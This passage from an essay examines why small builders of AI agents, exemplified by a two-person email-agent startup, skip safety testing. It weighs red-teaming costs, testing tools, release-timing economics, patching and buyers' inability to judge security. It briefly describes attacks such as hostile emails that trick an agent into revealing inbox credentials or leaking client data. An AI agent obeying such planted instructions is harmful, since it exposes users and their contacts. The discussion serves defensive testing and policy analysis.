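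For this reason, a few skilled attacks can provide more evidence than thousands of routine ones. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails to break an agent, the odds that the agent is safe go up ninefold. A tester using a fixed list of prompts to tell whether an agent fails 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to get equally strong evidence. The campaign is useful because it breaks unsafe agents more often than safe ones, and if it would break 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence.

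Hiring skilled attackers to test a product is expensive. In October 2025, Razorthorn's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) listed AI red-teaming for British public bodies at £1,000 to £1,350 a day before tax. Another supplier's *Services Rate Card* (2026) lists AI penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break in, at £1,600 a day. At these rates, five days of testing would cost between £5,000 and £8,000, or £125 to £200 for each of the team's 40 users.

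Whole projects cost more, though the available figures are for conventional software and networks and come from firms that sell the service. Synack's *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?* lists 2026 prices starting at $5,000 and averaging $18,300. TrustedSec quotes $40,000 to $80,000 for a red-team assessment of a company with 100 to 1,000 employees. A two-person company has far less to attack, so it should pay nearer the bottom of these ranges.

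AI may make testing cheaper. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an AI system called ARTEMIS, whose cheaper version cost $18.21 an hour to run. The paper puts the average American penetration tester's pay at $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour, and consultancies charge clients considerably more. However, ARTEMIS attacked computer networks, which takes a different skill from getting an email assistant to misbehave.

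### Not knowing what to test

The two friends also have too few users to learn from, and money doesn't solve that. They have to guess which tasks to test, whereas a company with a million users can draw its test tasks from what people actually ask for.

Good test tasks are hard to find, even for established teams. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked in regulated fields with no public data and spent months collecting examples and having experts label them. Another team customized its agent so heavily for each client that no common set of tasks would fit. Checking the answers can be just as hard. Code either passes its tests or doesn't, but an insurance agent's mistake may come to light only when a patient's approval is delayed or money goes missing. Some of an email agent's mistakes, such as a wrong time zone, are easy to detect automatically, but only the client may ever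 notice a tactless reply.

The friends could ask a model to invent a thousand inboxes. This costs little money and catches more problems than not testing, but invented inboxes tend to be tidy and are unlikely to include one from a user who forwards everything from an old work address and signs with a nickname. The 3/n bound applies to the population from which the tests came, so 3,000 clean trials on invented inboxes would show that the agent is reliable on those, but not necessarily on real users' inboxes.

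Having customers doesn't guarantee good tests either. *AlphaEval* (2026), which built a benchmark from companies' real requirements, surveyed 27 AI product companies. It found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, 25.9% had no explicit criteria for judging them, and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task. The benchmark has 94 tasks, so passing all of them would show only that an agent's failure rate is below about 3% on similar work.

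With few users, rare failures also take longer to appear after release. Suppose the agent sends one reply a day on its own for each user, and 1 reply in 1,000 goes seriously wrong. With 40 users, it sends 40 replies a day, so the expected wait for the first failure is 25 days. With 40,000 users, the expected wait is 36 minutes. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one failure takes 75 days with 40 users and less than two hours with 40,000.

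These waits hold only if every affected user notices the fault and reports it to the builder. If only one in ten does, the smaller product waits 250 days on average for its first report. The team has four months of money left, and in that time its 40 users would receive about 4,800 automatic replies. A rarer fault, affecting 1 reply in 10,000, has a 62% chance of not appearing in that period.

A product with few users also does less damage while the fault lasts. At 1 failure in 1,000, the 40 users would suffer about 15 failures a year. Spending $5,500 on testing to prevent all of them would pay for itself only if each failure cost more than about $380. For the product with 40,000 users, the break-even point is 38 cents per failure. So a small builder who tests less than a large one isn't necessarily being careless. But this comparison works only for separate accidents that each do modest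 damage. One email that exposes a client list could easily cost more than $380, and an attacker can target all 40 users in an afternoon. A product can also gain thousands of users in a week while still running the version its builder tested for 40.

### How far the cost is falling

**Cheaper models** reduce the cost of testing only if they go into the product or do a supporting job, such as playing the part of a user. Kapoor and colleagues report that the price of OpenAI's o3 model dropped 80% after its release, and the models they tested ranged from $0.10 to $15 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). But a test has to use the same model as the product, because the same harness can be much easier to attack with one model than with another.

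The harness also affects the cost of testing. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same set of web tasks with two combinations of harness and model. One run cost $171 and the other $1,577, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison in which costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold. Simplifying a wasteful harness saves money on every test and every customer, but it takes engineering time and doesn't reduce the number of situations to test.

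**Test selection** means running only some of the available tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues compared fourteen ways to choose them. One of the best for estimating a success rate sorts tasks into groups by features such as subject and length, then takes one from each group in turn. For a coding agent running GPT 5.2 Codex, this method cut a benchmark from 500 tasks to 100 and the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points.

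An error of 0.8 points is small enough to show whether an agent is broadly any good, but too large to measure rare failures. It is eight times a 1-in-1,000 failure rate, and even 100 trials without a failure can only show that the rate is below 3%. A builder looking for faults needs a different way to choose tasks. When Asgari and colleagues had a separate model judge how difficult each task looked and ran those it rated hardest first, 53.0% of the chosen tasks exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen ones. Someone still has to write the full set of tasks and diagnose the failures.

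Ndzomga used only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The smaller sets ranked agents in nearly the same order but were much worse at predicting their actual scores. The method suits a public leaderboard better than a small builder, who needs to know how often one agent fails and has no results from earlier agents.

A team that is still choosing a model can save more. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a method called successive halving, which gives every candidate a small test budget, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors. Testing all 34 candidates on every coding task would have cost $5,399.89. With $353.62, or 6.55% of that, successive halving chose a candidate that was affordable and statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one 80% of the time. The simulation used the cost of each task in advance,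 which a real team can't do, and the advantage shrank without this information. The method also picks the agent that completes the most tasks, which may not be the safest one.

**Early stopping** ends a test run once its result looks clear. Shi and colleagues trained a small program on past runs to recognize when an agent was about to succeed, or about to fail, for example because it kept retrying the same edit and getting the same error. Across three benchmarks, the program saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and its predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. But it learned from more than 21,000 runs by other agents on the same tasks, and no such runs exist for the friends' fifty inboxes. Stopping early is also risky in a safety test, because an agent that has written a perfect reply may then copy it to the wrong person, and a run that ended at the reply would count as a success.

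**Free tools** save a lot of programming. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs and scores evaluations. Microsoft's PyRIT sends a system large numbers of attacks and varies them automatically. Anthropic's Petri uses one model to probe another in simulated conversations and a third to grade the transcripts. The leaderboard's harness is also free, and Kapoor and colleagues estimate that it cuts setup time for a standard benchmark from as much as a person-week to hours.

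The builder still pays the model fees. Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* describes a consultancy's trial of another such tool, Promptfoo, on a working agent, and notes that every attack runs the agent's full workload. The builder also has to connect the tool to the agent, create fake mailboxes so that no test email reaches a real person, describe the harms that matter and read the results. Ready-made attacks cover only known tricks, so someone who studied this particular agent might still be able to break it even if it passed every test. A builder who has never done this probably needs several days to run a first useful test.

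Automated test writing has made the biggest difference to the ordinary code in the harness. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which has a model write tests and lets it look up how the parts of the program fit together, so that it can imitate a valid model reply or tool request. They used it on 100 functions in each of eleven codebases. It found 122 bugs, 34 of them already known, for $81.64 in model fees, or 67 cents per bug and about $7.40 per codebase.

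One of the bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that saves a history of its actions to a file. It is supposed to mask passwords in that file, but the code didn't mask passwords stored in a list inside another list. A small team could easily make the same mistake and never notice it, because the agent would still work.

The low price doesn't include the labor of checking failed tests. The researchers inspected each one by hand, since a test can fail because the test itself is wrong. In a separate trial on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, HarnessTester appeared to detect 50, but 7 of those were false alarms. It therefore caught 43, or 17%, even though the researchers had told it which functions to examine. The best rival tools caught two. So the method is a cheap way to find some bugs, but passing its tests is poor evidence that none are left. It also doesn't test the model's own choices.

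**The model maker's safety work** comes with the rented model. Large companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and resist planted instructions, and they spread the cost over all their users. For a small builder this is probably the most valuable protection available, and it takes no time to obtain. But the builder still has to attack the finished email agent, because the maker has never seen its tools, permissions or users, and the maker's own tests have limits. Kaur compared the sizes of eight sets of safety tests with the number of trials needed and found them adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

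### What the two friends could afford

The team can't show a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000 on realistic tasks, whatever it spends, because it doesn't have enough realistic tasks. But if it can put together 300 varied test emails, one pass would cost about $130 to $550 at the prices above, and a clean result would suggest a failure rate below 1% on similar emails. Reading the results at two minutes each would take ten hours. If a generator like HarnessTester worked as well on the team's harness, it would add less than $10 in fees and perhaps a day of sorting real bugs from false alarms. The team could spend another two days sending hostile emails to its agent, using a free tool to help.

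Altogether this might take one founder a week or two and cost less than $600. One week is about a seventeenth of the runway, so the time is a bigger burden on the team than the fees. The testing would catch many ordinary faults and the best-known attacks, but a determined attacker might still get through.

A lack of money can therefore explain why small builders don't hire professional red-teamers or run thousands of trials on every version. It is a much weaker explanation for why Dai and colleagues found almost no attack tests in open-source agents, since planting one hostile email in a test inbox and running the agent on it costs a few dollars at most.

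## When it pays to release early and repair later

Whether the two friends should spend a week or two on testing depends on what else they could do with that time. A builder who thinks only about money should keep testing until another week would cost more in wages and lost revenue than it would remove in expected loss. Expected loss is the cost of each possible failure multiplied by its probability. This builder counts only losses to the business, such as refunds or lost customers.

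Engineers have used versions of this rule for decades. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes a classic one by Goel and Okumoto. Their rule compares the cost of repairing a fault during testing with the usually much higher cost of repairing it in use, and adds a charge for each week of testing, which can include the cost of late delivery. If that charge is high enough, the cheapest plan is to release without testing.

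### An illustrative example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose releasing an untested agent would cause $200,000 of expected harm, counting everyone's losses. Testing reduces that expected harm at a continuous rate of 0.2 a week, which leaves 82% of it after one week and 37% after five. Each week of testing costs $4,000 in wages and fees, and each week of delay costs $6,000 in lost revenue.

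Expected harm after t weeks of testing is 200,000 × e^(−0.2t). For a builder who bears all of it, testing at first removes loss at a rate of 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 a week. The rate falls as faults become harder to find, and the builder should stop when it reaches the weekly cost of $10,000:

40,000 × e^(−0.2t) = 10,000

t = ln(4) / 0.2 ≈ 6.9 weeks

Now suppose the builder bears only a quarter of the harm, and customers and strangers bear the rest. Testing then saves the builder $10,000 a week at first and less after that. It never pays for itself, so the builder releases at once. If delay cost nothing, the same builder would have only the $4,000 to recover and would test for 4.6 weeks.

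| Share of harm the builder bears | Weekly cost of delay | Weeks of testing | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $6,000 | 6.9 | $50,000 |
| All | None | 11.5 | $20,000 |
| A quarter | $6,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
| A quarter | None | 4.6 | $80,000 |

The example helps separate the explanations for releasing before testing. Lack of money acts mainly through the $4,000 cost of testing, and rivals act mainly through the $6,000 cost of delay. The builder who bears a quarter of the harm would test for 2.6 weeks if a foundation paid the whole testing bill, 4.6 weeks if delay cost nothing instead, or 6.9 weeks if made to bear all the harm. Different invented numbers would change the order, but a builder who releases at once may be responding to the testing bill, the cost of delay, or the fact that others bear most of the harm.

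Better testing tools can lengthen or shorten testing, depending on how much of the harm the builder bears. If testing removed harm twice as fast, a builder who bears a quarter of the harm would test for 1.7 weeks instead of not at all, while one who bears all of it would test for 5.2 weeks instead of 6.9.

The $200,000 is the hardest number to estimate because a team with few users has almost no data on it. Founders who believe in their product will probably guess low.

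### When arriving first matters most

In some markets, a vendor that releases a few weeks late can lose far more than those weeks' revenue. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* traces this to three common features of information technology. A product often becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The first copy is expensive to make but later copies cost almost nothing, so competition on price alone pushes prices toward zero. Customers who have invested in one product also find it expensive to switch. One firm tends to dominate such markets, and a vendor that arrives later with a better product may find few customers left to win.

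Anderson therefore considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many of these markets. Another firm in Microsoft's position would have had the same incentive, although people blamed the attitude on Bill Gates's character. Anderson also explained that a vendor in this race might leave out protections on purpose, because it needs other companies to write programs for its platform and strict security makes their work harder.

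The argument fits some agents better than others. It could apply to an agent with its own extension store, where more users attract more extensions, which in turn attract more users. These effects are much weaker for the email agent. A user gains nothing when a stranger signs up, and a rival's agent can also use the video-meeting extension because it follows the common MCP standard. Saved preferences make switching a little annoying. The two friends would lose some sales by releasing late, but probably not the whole market.

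Even where these effects are strong, the first product doesn't always win. When Facebook started, MySpace and Friendster were already established competitors, according to the Masters of Scale podcast episode *Imperfect is perfect*.

### Why patches favor large vendors

A company can have good reason to release early even when it isn't racing competitors. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modeled a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend repairing it afterward. If the firm waits, the product has fewer bugs, but customers get it later.

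The model depends on patches having a fixed cost. If a repair costs $5,000, that is $125 per user with 40 users and 12.5 cents per user with 40,000. Recalling 40,000 faulty cars, by contrast, costs roughly a thousand times as much as recalling 40. Arora and colleagues found that a larger market gives a software vendor reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and repair them later. In their version for physical goods, market size does not affect quality.

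Suppose the number of customers doubles. A month's delay now withholds twice as much benefit, and each bug does twice as much harm, so the two effects roughly cancel. But a patch costs the same as before and protects twice as many people. The firm can therefore justify spending more on patches, which reduces the harm each bug does and makes delaying the release less valuable.

Arora and colleagues also found that a software monopolist releases *later*, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. One explanation is that the monopolist can't charge for all the benefit users get from an earlier release, so it gives that benefit too little weight. The result is a reason not to assume that every early release is a mistake. It may not apply to an agent whose failures mostly hurt people who never bought it, because they can't respond to bugs by paying less.

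The model makes it harder to explain why small builders release early. With 40 users, a patch costs a lot per user, so a small vendor has less reason than a large one to rush out a buggy product and repair it later. Testing also costs a lot per user, as the previous section showed, which could explain why a small team tests little but not why it hurries. Two founders could skip the tests and still spend another month on features.

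Part of the answer may be that many agents run on the builder's own servers. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) extended this line of research to hosted software, where the vendor runs the program for its customers and pays a larger share of what defects cost. In the paper, the hosted vendor releases earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves, repairs a smaller proportion of those defects, and still makes more profit. This contradicts the simple rule above, by which a vendor who pays more of the cost should test for longer. A plausible reason is that the hosted vendor can protect every customer at once by repairing one copy. Customers aren't necessarily worse off, because in some cases the hosted product has fewer defects after patching than would be socially efficient.

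The email agent is hosted, so the two friends have some of this advantage. It makes an early release less costly, but they still need a reason to want one.

### Where a small builder's hurry comes from

**Runway** is the obvious candidate. But CB Insights, which sells data on private companies, considers running out of money the final stage of a company's failure and rarely the root cause. It studied 431 venture-backed companies that had shut down since 2023 and identified reasons for 385 of them. Of those 385, 70% had run out of capital. The median company closed 22 months after it last raised money. The underlying causes included a product that too few people wanted (43%) and bad timing or economic conditions (29%).

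This gives a team with enough money for four months a reason to release before testing. It most urgently needs to know whether anybody wants the agent, and it can't learn that from red-teaming. It can learn it just as well by releasing an insecure agent as a secure one, and sooner. The figures don't prove that founders reason this way, since they cover only companies that closed and don't include how long anyone tested.

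Limited runway also means that some weeks of delay do more harm than others. The two friends have about 17 weeks of money. Suppose investors want to see 12 weeks of growth and then take four weeks to decide. One week of testing would barely hurt the friends' chances, but three weeks would leave them two weeks short and could end the company. Counting every week of delay as a $6,000 loss misses this difference. A founder in that position might reasonably run the one-week version of the tests, or might skip them out of a vague sense that there is no time.

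A short runway can also make late failures seem less important. In the previous section's example, a rare fault in a product with 40 users would take 250 days on average to produce its first report. By then the friends will have either raised more money or closed the company, and if they have closed it, there will be no company left to deal with the report.

Investors' milestones could push in the same direction. In *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, Hellmann and Puri (2000) found that high-tech startups in Silicon Valley with venture capital brought their products to market significantly faster than those without it. The difference was especially large for companies with an innovative product. If lack of money were the main reason startups hurry, one would expect those with funding to take longer.

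But the pattern has other explanations. Investors may choose companies that are already close to launch, and their money lets companies hire engineers who finish the product sooner. Time to market also includes everything from design to sales, so a faster company hasn't necessarily tested less. The study dates from the era of boxed software and early websites. It doesn't establish that investors make startups careless, though it is decent evidence that money doesn't slow them down.

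Raising money doesn't end the pressure either. Walker (2026), in *Seed Series A and B Startups Fail at Similar Rates*, compared companies at the first three usual stages of investment and found that about the same share at each stage reached the next one within two years. A team that meets one funding deadline soon faces another, with similar odds of meeting it.

**Copying by a large AI company** is a particular worry for anyone who rents a model, because the model's owner could add the same feature to its own product. Three weeks of testing would use up about 12% of the two friends' time to sell without that competitor if they expect it in six months, or about 3% if they expect it in two years. But the fear of being copied can also be a reason to wait, since a public release shows the large company what to copy.

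There is little evidence that this fear changes release dates. Fortune's *Why startups fail according to their founders* (2014) reports a poll in which 29% of founders blamed a lack of capital for their company's failure and 19% blamed superior competition. Founders may prefer some explanations to others, and the poll didn't ask about testing. Ralston (2017), former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote in *YC's Essential Startup Advice* that startups "always die of suicide not murder". Y Combinator, whose advice many founders follow, tells them not to think about rivals at all in the first year or two.

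**The need for feedback** has the most direct support. The same advice starts with launching right away, because only real customers can show whether the product meets their needs. That reasoning would apply equally to a rich builder with no competitors. Ralston does require that the product already be useful enough to outweigh its faults, which is a sensible test for most software. An agent with access to somebody's email could pass it easily and still be dangerous, because the user sees the time saved every day but sees the security flaw only after an attack.

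*In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) reports from interviews that developers of AI features who have no background in machine learning often release a prototype after checking it by hand, then judge its quality from usage data and complaints. The paper suggests a reason that has little to do with money. Someone who trains a model has to evaluate it while training it, but a rented model is already trained, so a developer can build a whole product without reaching the step where evaluation would normally happen.

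Real use also supplies test material, such as support tickets, that a team without users doesn't have. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, which is enough early on because changes to a young product tend to have large effects. In the case studies by Pan and colleagues, five teams had built their own benchmarks, and four of them used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

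But builders can get much of this feedback without a public launch. The two friends already have 40 trial users who can show them whether the product is useful and where it fails. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* also advises teams to begin by writing down the checks they already do by hand, which requires no users. Builders who need feedback have good reason to give an agent to a few people quickly, but not to skip an afternoon of testing it with hostile emails.

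### What early release gets right

Users find faults that testers miss. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) quotes a 2002 memo from Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive at the time. He wrote that automatic error reports had helped the company deal with 29% of the errors involving Windows XP and its programs in one update, and eliminate more than half of all Office XP errors in another. Testers often can't reproduce such errors even with the same input, because a particular user's combination of files and other software causes them.

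In August and Niculescu's model, the firm looks for bugs until release and its users find them afterward. Users find bugs faster as their number grows, so the users of a popular product can soon do far more testing than the firm could pay for. Bugs that surface early also annoy few people, because few have adopted the product yet. Both effects favor an early release.

However, August and Niculescu found cases in which a firm should release later when its users report more bugs. Every report costs money to process, so a developer whose code has many bugs may save money by fixing them before release.

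This benefit is also smaller for the builders most likely to rely on it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received 2.5 million crash reports a day around 2010. The two friends have 40 users, and an agent that writes to the wrong Sarah doesn't crash, so it sends no automatic report.

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) describes earlier work by Jiang and colleagues in which a firm that keeps testing after release can release sooner, with more bugs in the product, and still have fewer failures over the product's life. Gal-Or and colleagues study bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report a vulnerability privately. A bounty costs a small company nothing until somebody finds a flaw, and in their basic model a workable bounty program makes an earlier release more profitable. They warn that this holds in practice only if the company can read the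 reports, check them and issue repairs safely. Two founders may struggle with that, particularly now that people can use software to produce large numbers of poor reports.

Delay hurts users too. If the email agent would save each person two hours a week and 1,000 people are waiting for it, they lose 6,000 hours during three weeks of testing. A fair calculation has to include those hours as well as the harm from bugs.

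The best compromise is often a staged release, in which developers start with a small group of users and add more as they find problems. Mark Zuckerberg told Masters of Scale that a Facebook engineer could launch a new version to perhaps 10,000 or 50,000 people and measure the effects before it went to everyone else. Most small developers have fewer than 10,000 users, but they can still admit new ones gradually.

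Staging reduces the harm done while a flaw is being repaired, but not the harm done before someone reports it. Suppose again that the email agent sends one reply a day per user, that one in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, and that one victim in ten reports it. On average, ten replies go wrong up to and including the first one reported, however many users there are. A smaller group only takes longer to reach that point. If the repair then takes three days, 40,000 users suffer another 120 bad replies, while 40 users will probably suffer none. So staging is most valuable when repairs are slow. It also gives little protection against an attacker who finds a flaw early and waits to exploit it until the agent has more users.

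Reid Hoffman, the podcast's host and a co-founder of LinkedIn, famously advises founders that if their first release doesn't embarrass them, they waited too long. But in the same episode he says that a company launched too soon if its product brings lawsuits or drives away users, and he tells founders to distinguish mistakes they can fix from fatal ones. Zuckerberg abandoned "move fast and break things" when Facebook was spending more time repairing bugs than it gained by moving quickly.

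Zuckerberg also says he lets employees try most ideas unless the answer to "is this going to destroy the company?" is yes. That is a sensible way to protect a company, but it leaves out harm to everyone else. An email agent could leak a client list and ruin a user's relationship with a customer without putting its maker out of business.

### Where repair fails

How much a builder should test before release depends heavily on how much harm a patch can prevent. In the example, the builder who bears all of the $200,000 would test for 6.9 weeks. If quick patches after release could prevent half the harm at little cost, 3.5 weeks would be enough. If they could prevent three quarters or more, this builder too should release at once. An outsider who sees an untested agent launch can't tell whether its maker has an excellent repair plan or expects other people to pay for the damage.

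Patches do little about actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. An agent with access to a bank account or a file store could also send money to a thief or delete the only copy of a document. Builders can make some of these mistakes repairable. If the harness holds each reply for ten minutes before sending it, the user has a chance to stop it, and the feature still saves time. But the delay helps only if someone checks the pending replies, which automatic replies are meant to make unnecessary.

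**Stolen credentials** can still work after the team fixes the flaw that exposed them. The email agent holds a digital key to each user's inbox. If an attacker tricks the agent into revealing keys, the team has to patch the flaw, cancel every key that might have leaked, and ask users to reconnect their accounts. By then, the attacker may have used an inbox to reset the user's passwords on other services, which the team doesn't control. Leaks of personal information are worse because nobody can cancel a medical history or a list of clients.

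Repair also depends on the builder learning about a flaw before an attacker uses it. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000 (Anderson wrote 100,000, apparently a slip), so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1%. The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. In a new agent, some flaws are probably easy to find, and both sides would find those first, so basic attack tests are worth more than they would be in Anderson's example, though a two-person team has far fewer than 10 million hours for testing.

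Vendors sometimes choose not to fix a flaw they know about. In *Strategically Holding Back Bugs and Patches*, Vasek and Castellucci describe situations in which a vendor benefits from leaving a known bug unrepaired. A plan to release early and repair later therefore depends on whether the builder will have good enough reasons to make the repairs when the time comes.

Finally, a patch protects only users who install it. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues) tracked updates for ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million computers, covering 1,593 vulnerabilities disclosed between 2008 and 2012. The software companies were usually quick, and for 77% of the vulnerabilities, patching began within a week before or after public disclosure. Users were much slower. When attack code for a vulnerability came out, the median share of affected computers with the patch was at most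 14%.

The figures for seven of the programs show how much the method of delivering updates matters. The middle column gives the median for updates that reached half of the affected computers.

| Program | Days to reach half of affected computers | Updates that reached 90% during the study |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 50% |
| Safari | 123 | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 13% |
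| Flash Player | 247 | 5% |
| Wireshark | Never reached | 0% |

Chrome updated itself automatically from its first version, while Wireshark, a tool for analyzing network traffic, left updating to the user throughout the study. Even Chrome's updates took a median of 246 days to reach 90% of computers. Nappa and colleagues included installed copies that people rarely opened, which explains why an earlier study of browsers in active use found much faster updating. A forgotten copy can still be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to make the computer open it.

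The data come from people who ran Symantec's security software, and current desktop programs probably do better because automatic updates have become more common since 2012. But organizations are slow to install updates too. *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2023) tracked the web-server software of more than 150,000 medium and large American organizations from 2000 to 2018. Among those with severe vulnerabilities, 76% had not installed the free update six months after its release. Announcing that an update repaired a severe flaw didn't make organizations install it sooner. The credit-rating company Equifax had left an available patch uninstalled for two months when attackers used the flaw to take the private information of more than 143 million people.

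Organizations that used cloud hosting updated faster, which again favors an agent that runs on its builder's servers. But many agents and extensions run on users' machines. Shared code can also delay repairs. When two programs in the study by Nappa and colleagues contained the same vulnerable code, their patches came out a median of 11 days apart, and in one case 118 days apart, so the first patch could show attackers how to break into the program that was still unpatched. Agents that share a framework or an extension have the same weakness. An unpaid author who publishes an MCP server for strangers to download may have no way to update their copies or find out whom to warn.

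## What buyers can tell about an agent's safety

A builder who bears only part of the harm might still test if customers paid more for a tested agent, but customers can do that only if they can tell which agents have been tested. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, uses second-hand cars to explain how good products leave the market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones, a process called adverse selection.

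### A market of tested and untested agents

Suppose 100 builders sell email agents that look alike. A year's use of an untested agent is worth $180 to a buyer, after allowing for what might go wrong, and costs its builder $150 per customer to supply. Testing raises the cost by $100, to $250, and the value by $120, to $300, so it is worth doing.

Buyers who can't tell the two apart will pay the average value, which depends on how many builders test:

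| Builders who test | Price | Profit per customer, tested | Profit per customer, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $276 | $26 | $126 |
| 60 | $252 | $2 | $102 |
| 50 | $240 | −$10 | $90 |
| 0 | $180 | none sold | $30 |

With 60 careful builders, the market is barely stable. If two of them stop testing, the price falls to $249.60 and the other 58 lose 40 cents on every customer. Some of those 58 then stop testing or close, the price falls again, and eventually only untested agents are left. Buyers would have paid $260 for an agent they knew had been tested, but nobody can prove to them that an agent was tested.

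The problem is worse for agents than for Akerlof's cars, because a builder chooses whether to test, while the cars are already good or bad when they reach the market. Even with 80 careful builders, any one of them can save $100 per customer by skipping the tests, and the price drops by only $1.20. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore call this kind of problem hidden action, as when an insured driver takes risks that the insurer can't see.

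This result can occur without a shortage of money or competition from rivals. A rich builder loses the same $10 per customer when half the market tests. A builder with no rivals would still earn nothing extra for testing if buyers couldn't check whether it had tested.

The model applies only if buyers care about the harm that testing prevents, can't recognize a tested agent before they pay, and learn too little afterward to punish the seller of a bad one. Testing must also add noticeably to the seller's costs. The basic tests described earlier would cost the two friends less than $600 in fees, which is under $15 per user with 40 users and under 60 cents with 1,000. A builder could absorb 60 cents per user even if no buyer ever paid extra for testing. Adverse selection therefore explains why developers skip expensive testing better than it explains why they don't spend an afternoon sending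 their agent hostile emails.

In Akerlof's market for lemons, sellers know the quality of what they are selling. Anderson and Moore point out that software security is sometimes worse, because even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is. Two founders who have never attacked their own agent can't tell a buyer how well it resists attack.

### Which buyers can tell

**Consumers** fit the model well. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, as in the earlier example, a user who gets one automatic reply a day has a 97% chance of seeing no failure in a 30-day trial. With an agent ten times as safe, the chance is 99.7%, so the trial hardly distinguishes the two. Other users' reviews can reveal common annoyances, but not the risk of an attack that hasn't happened yet.

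Consumers may also care too little about harm to other people, a problem that better information wouldn't solve. Anderson and Moore describe an argument by the economist Hal Varian that a person might well spend $20 to stop a virus from destroying their own hard disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack a rich company. Similarly, a user might pay to keep an agent from embarrassing them but pay nothing to protect their clients' addresses.

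Business customers can ask for documents, question the founders and attack a trial account. Whether they do depends on the size of the purchase. A firm with ten employees would pay the two friends $2,400 a year, and one day of professional red-teaming would cost a large part of that. A bank with 10,000 employees could easily afford the testing but probably wouldn't give a two-person company access to its email.

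**Developers choosing open-source code** fit the model worst. The code is free, so careful authors don't quit over a price too low to cover testing. The tests are also public, and a developer can search a project for them in a few minutes. Developers who go by popularity instead will often choose badly, because popularity is a poor guide to how well a project is tested. Those who do look for attack tests will rarely find any, because few projects have them. Their problem is more a shortage of tested agents than an inability to recognize them.

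### Reputation

Akerlof expected brand names to help, because a seller with a valuable name loses future sales when its product disappoints. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), by Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal, tested for such a penalty by comparing software companies' share prices around the announcement of a vulnerability with the prices expected from movements in the rest of the market. On average, the vendor lost about 0.6% of its value. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready.

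For a company worth $10 billion, 0.6% is $60 million, which would pay for a great deal of testing. But the figure measures what investors expected in the first days, not how many customers left.

The two friends have no publicly traded shares that could fall after a newspaper report. If investors privately valued their company at $3 million, the same percentage loss would be $18,000, the cost of three weeks of delay in the earlier example. Telang and Wattal found that smaller vendors lost proportionally more, but those vendors were listed on a stock exchange and had customers and a reputation to lose. A flaw in a product with 40 users may never reach the press. If it does, the founders can close the product and open another under a new name. A company with enough money for four months also has little reason to protect a reputation that would benefit it in three years.

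Founders' own reputations have some value, particularly if they hope to raise money again. But a reputation for useful products is much easier to build than one for secure products, because users see a product's usefulness every day.

### Whether anyone rewards careful startups

A survey of AI startups offers some evidence on whether responsible behavior benefits a startup, although it covered bias and privacy rather than security testing. For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans contacted 3,790 startups in early 2021, and 225 (6%) responded. Of the 160 in their main table, 93 had written principles for the ethical use of AI.

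Because of their principles, 37 startups had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some of their training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the startups with principles had done at least one of these. The researchers didn't estimate how much money these decisions cost, and founders may have credited their principles with decisions they would have made anyway.

The survey didn't measure whether customers paid more to, or bought more from, startups with principles. Startups that shared data with a big technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and also 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. The big companies may prefer responsible partners, or may push their partners to adopt principles. Either way, they can see more of a startup's work than an ordinary customer can. The results on investors were mixed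 and concerned money that startups had already raised, so they can't show whether having principles helps a startup raise money.

Impink (2024) returned to the question in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, using 376 responses. Having an ethics policy was unrelated to raising more money, which makes sense because a policy is easy to write. Actions that required a sacrifice, such as dropping data or turning down business, were associated with more funding. Investors may have rewarded these actions, or startups that were already doing well may have been able to afford them.

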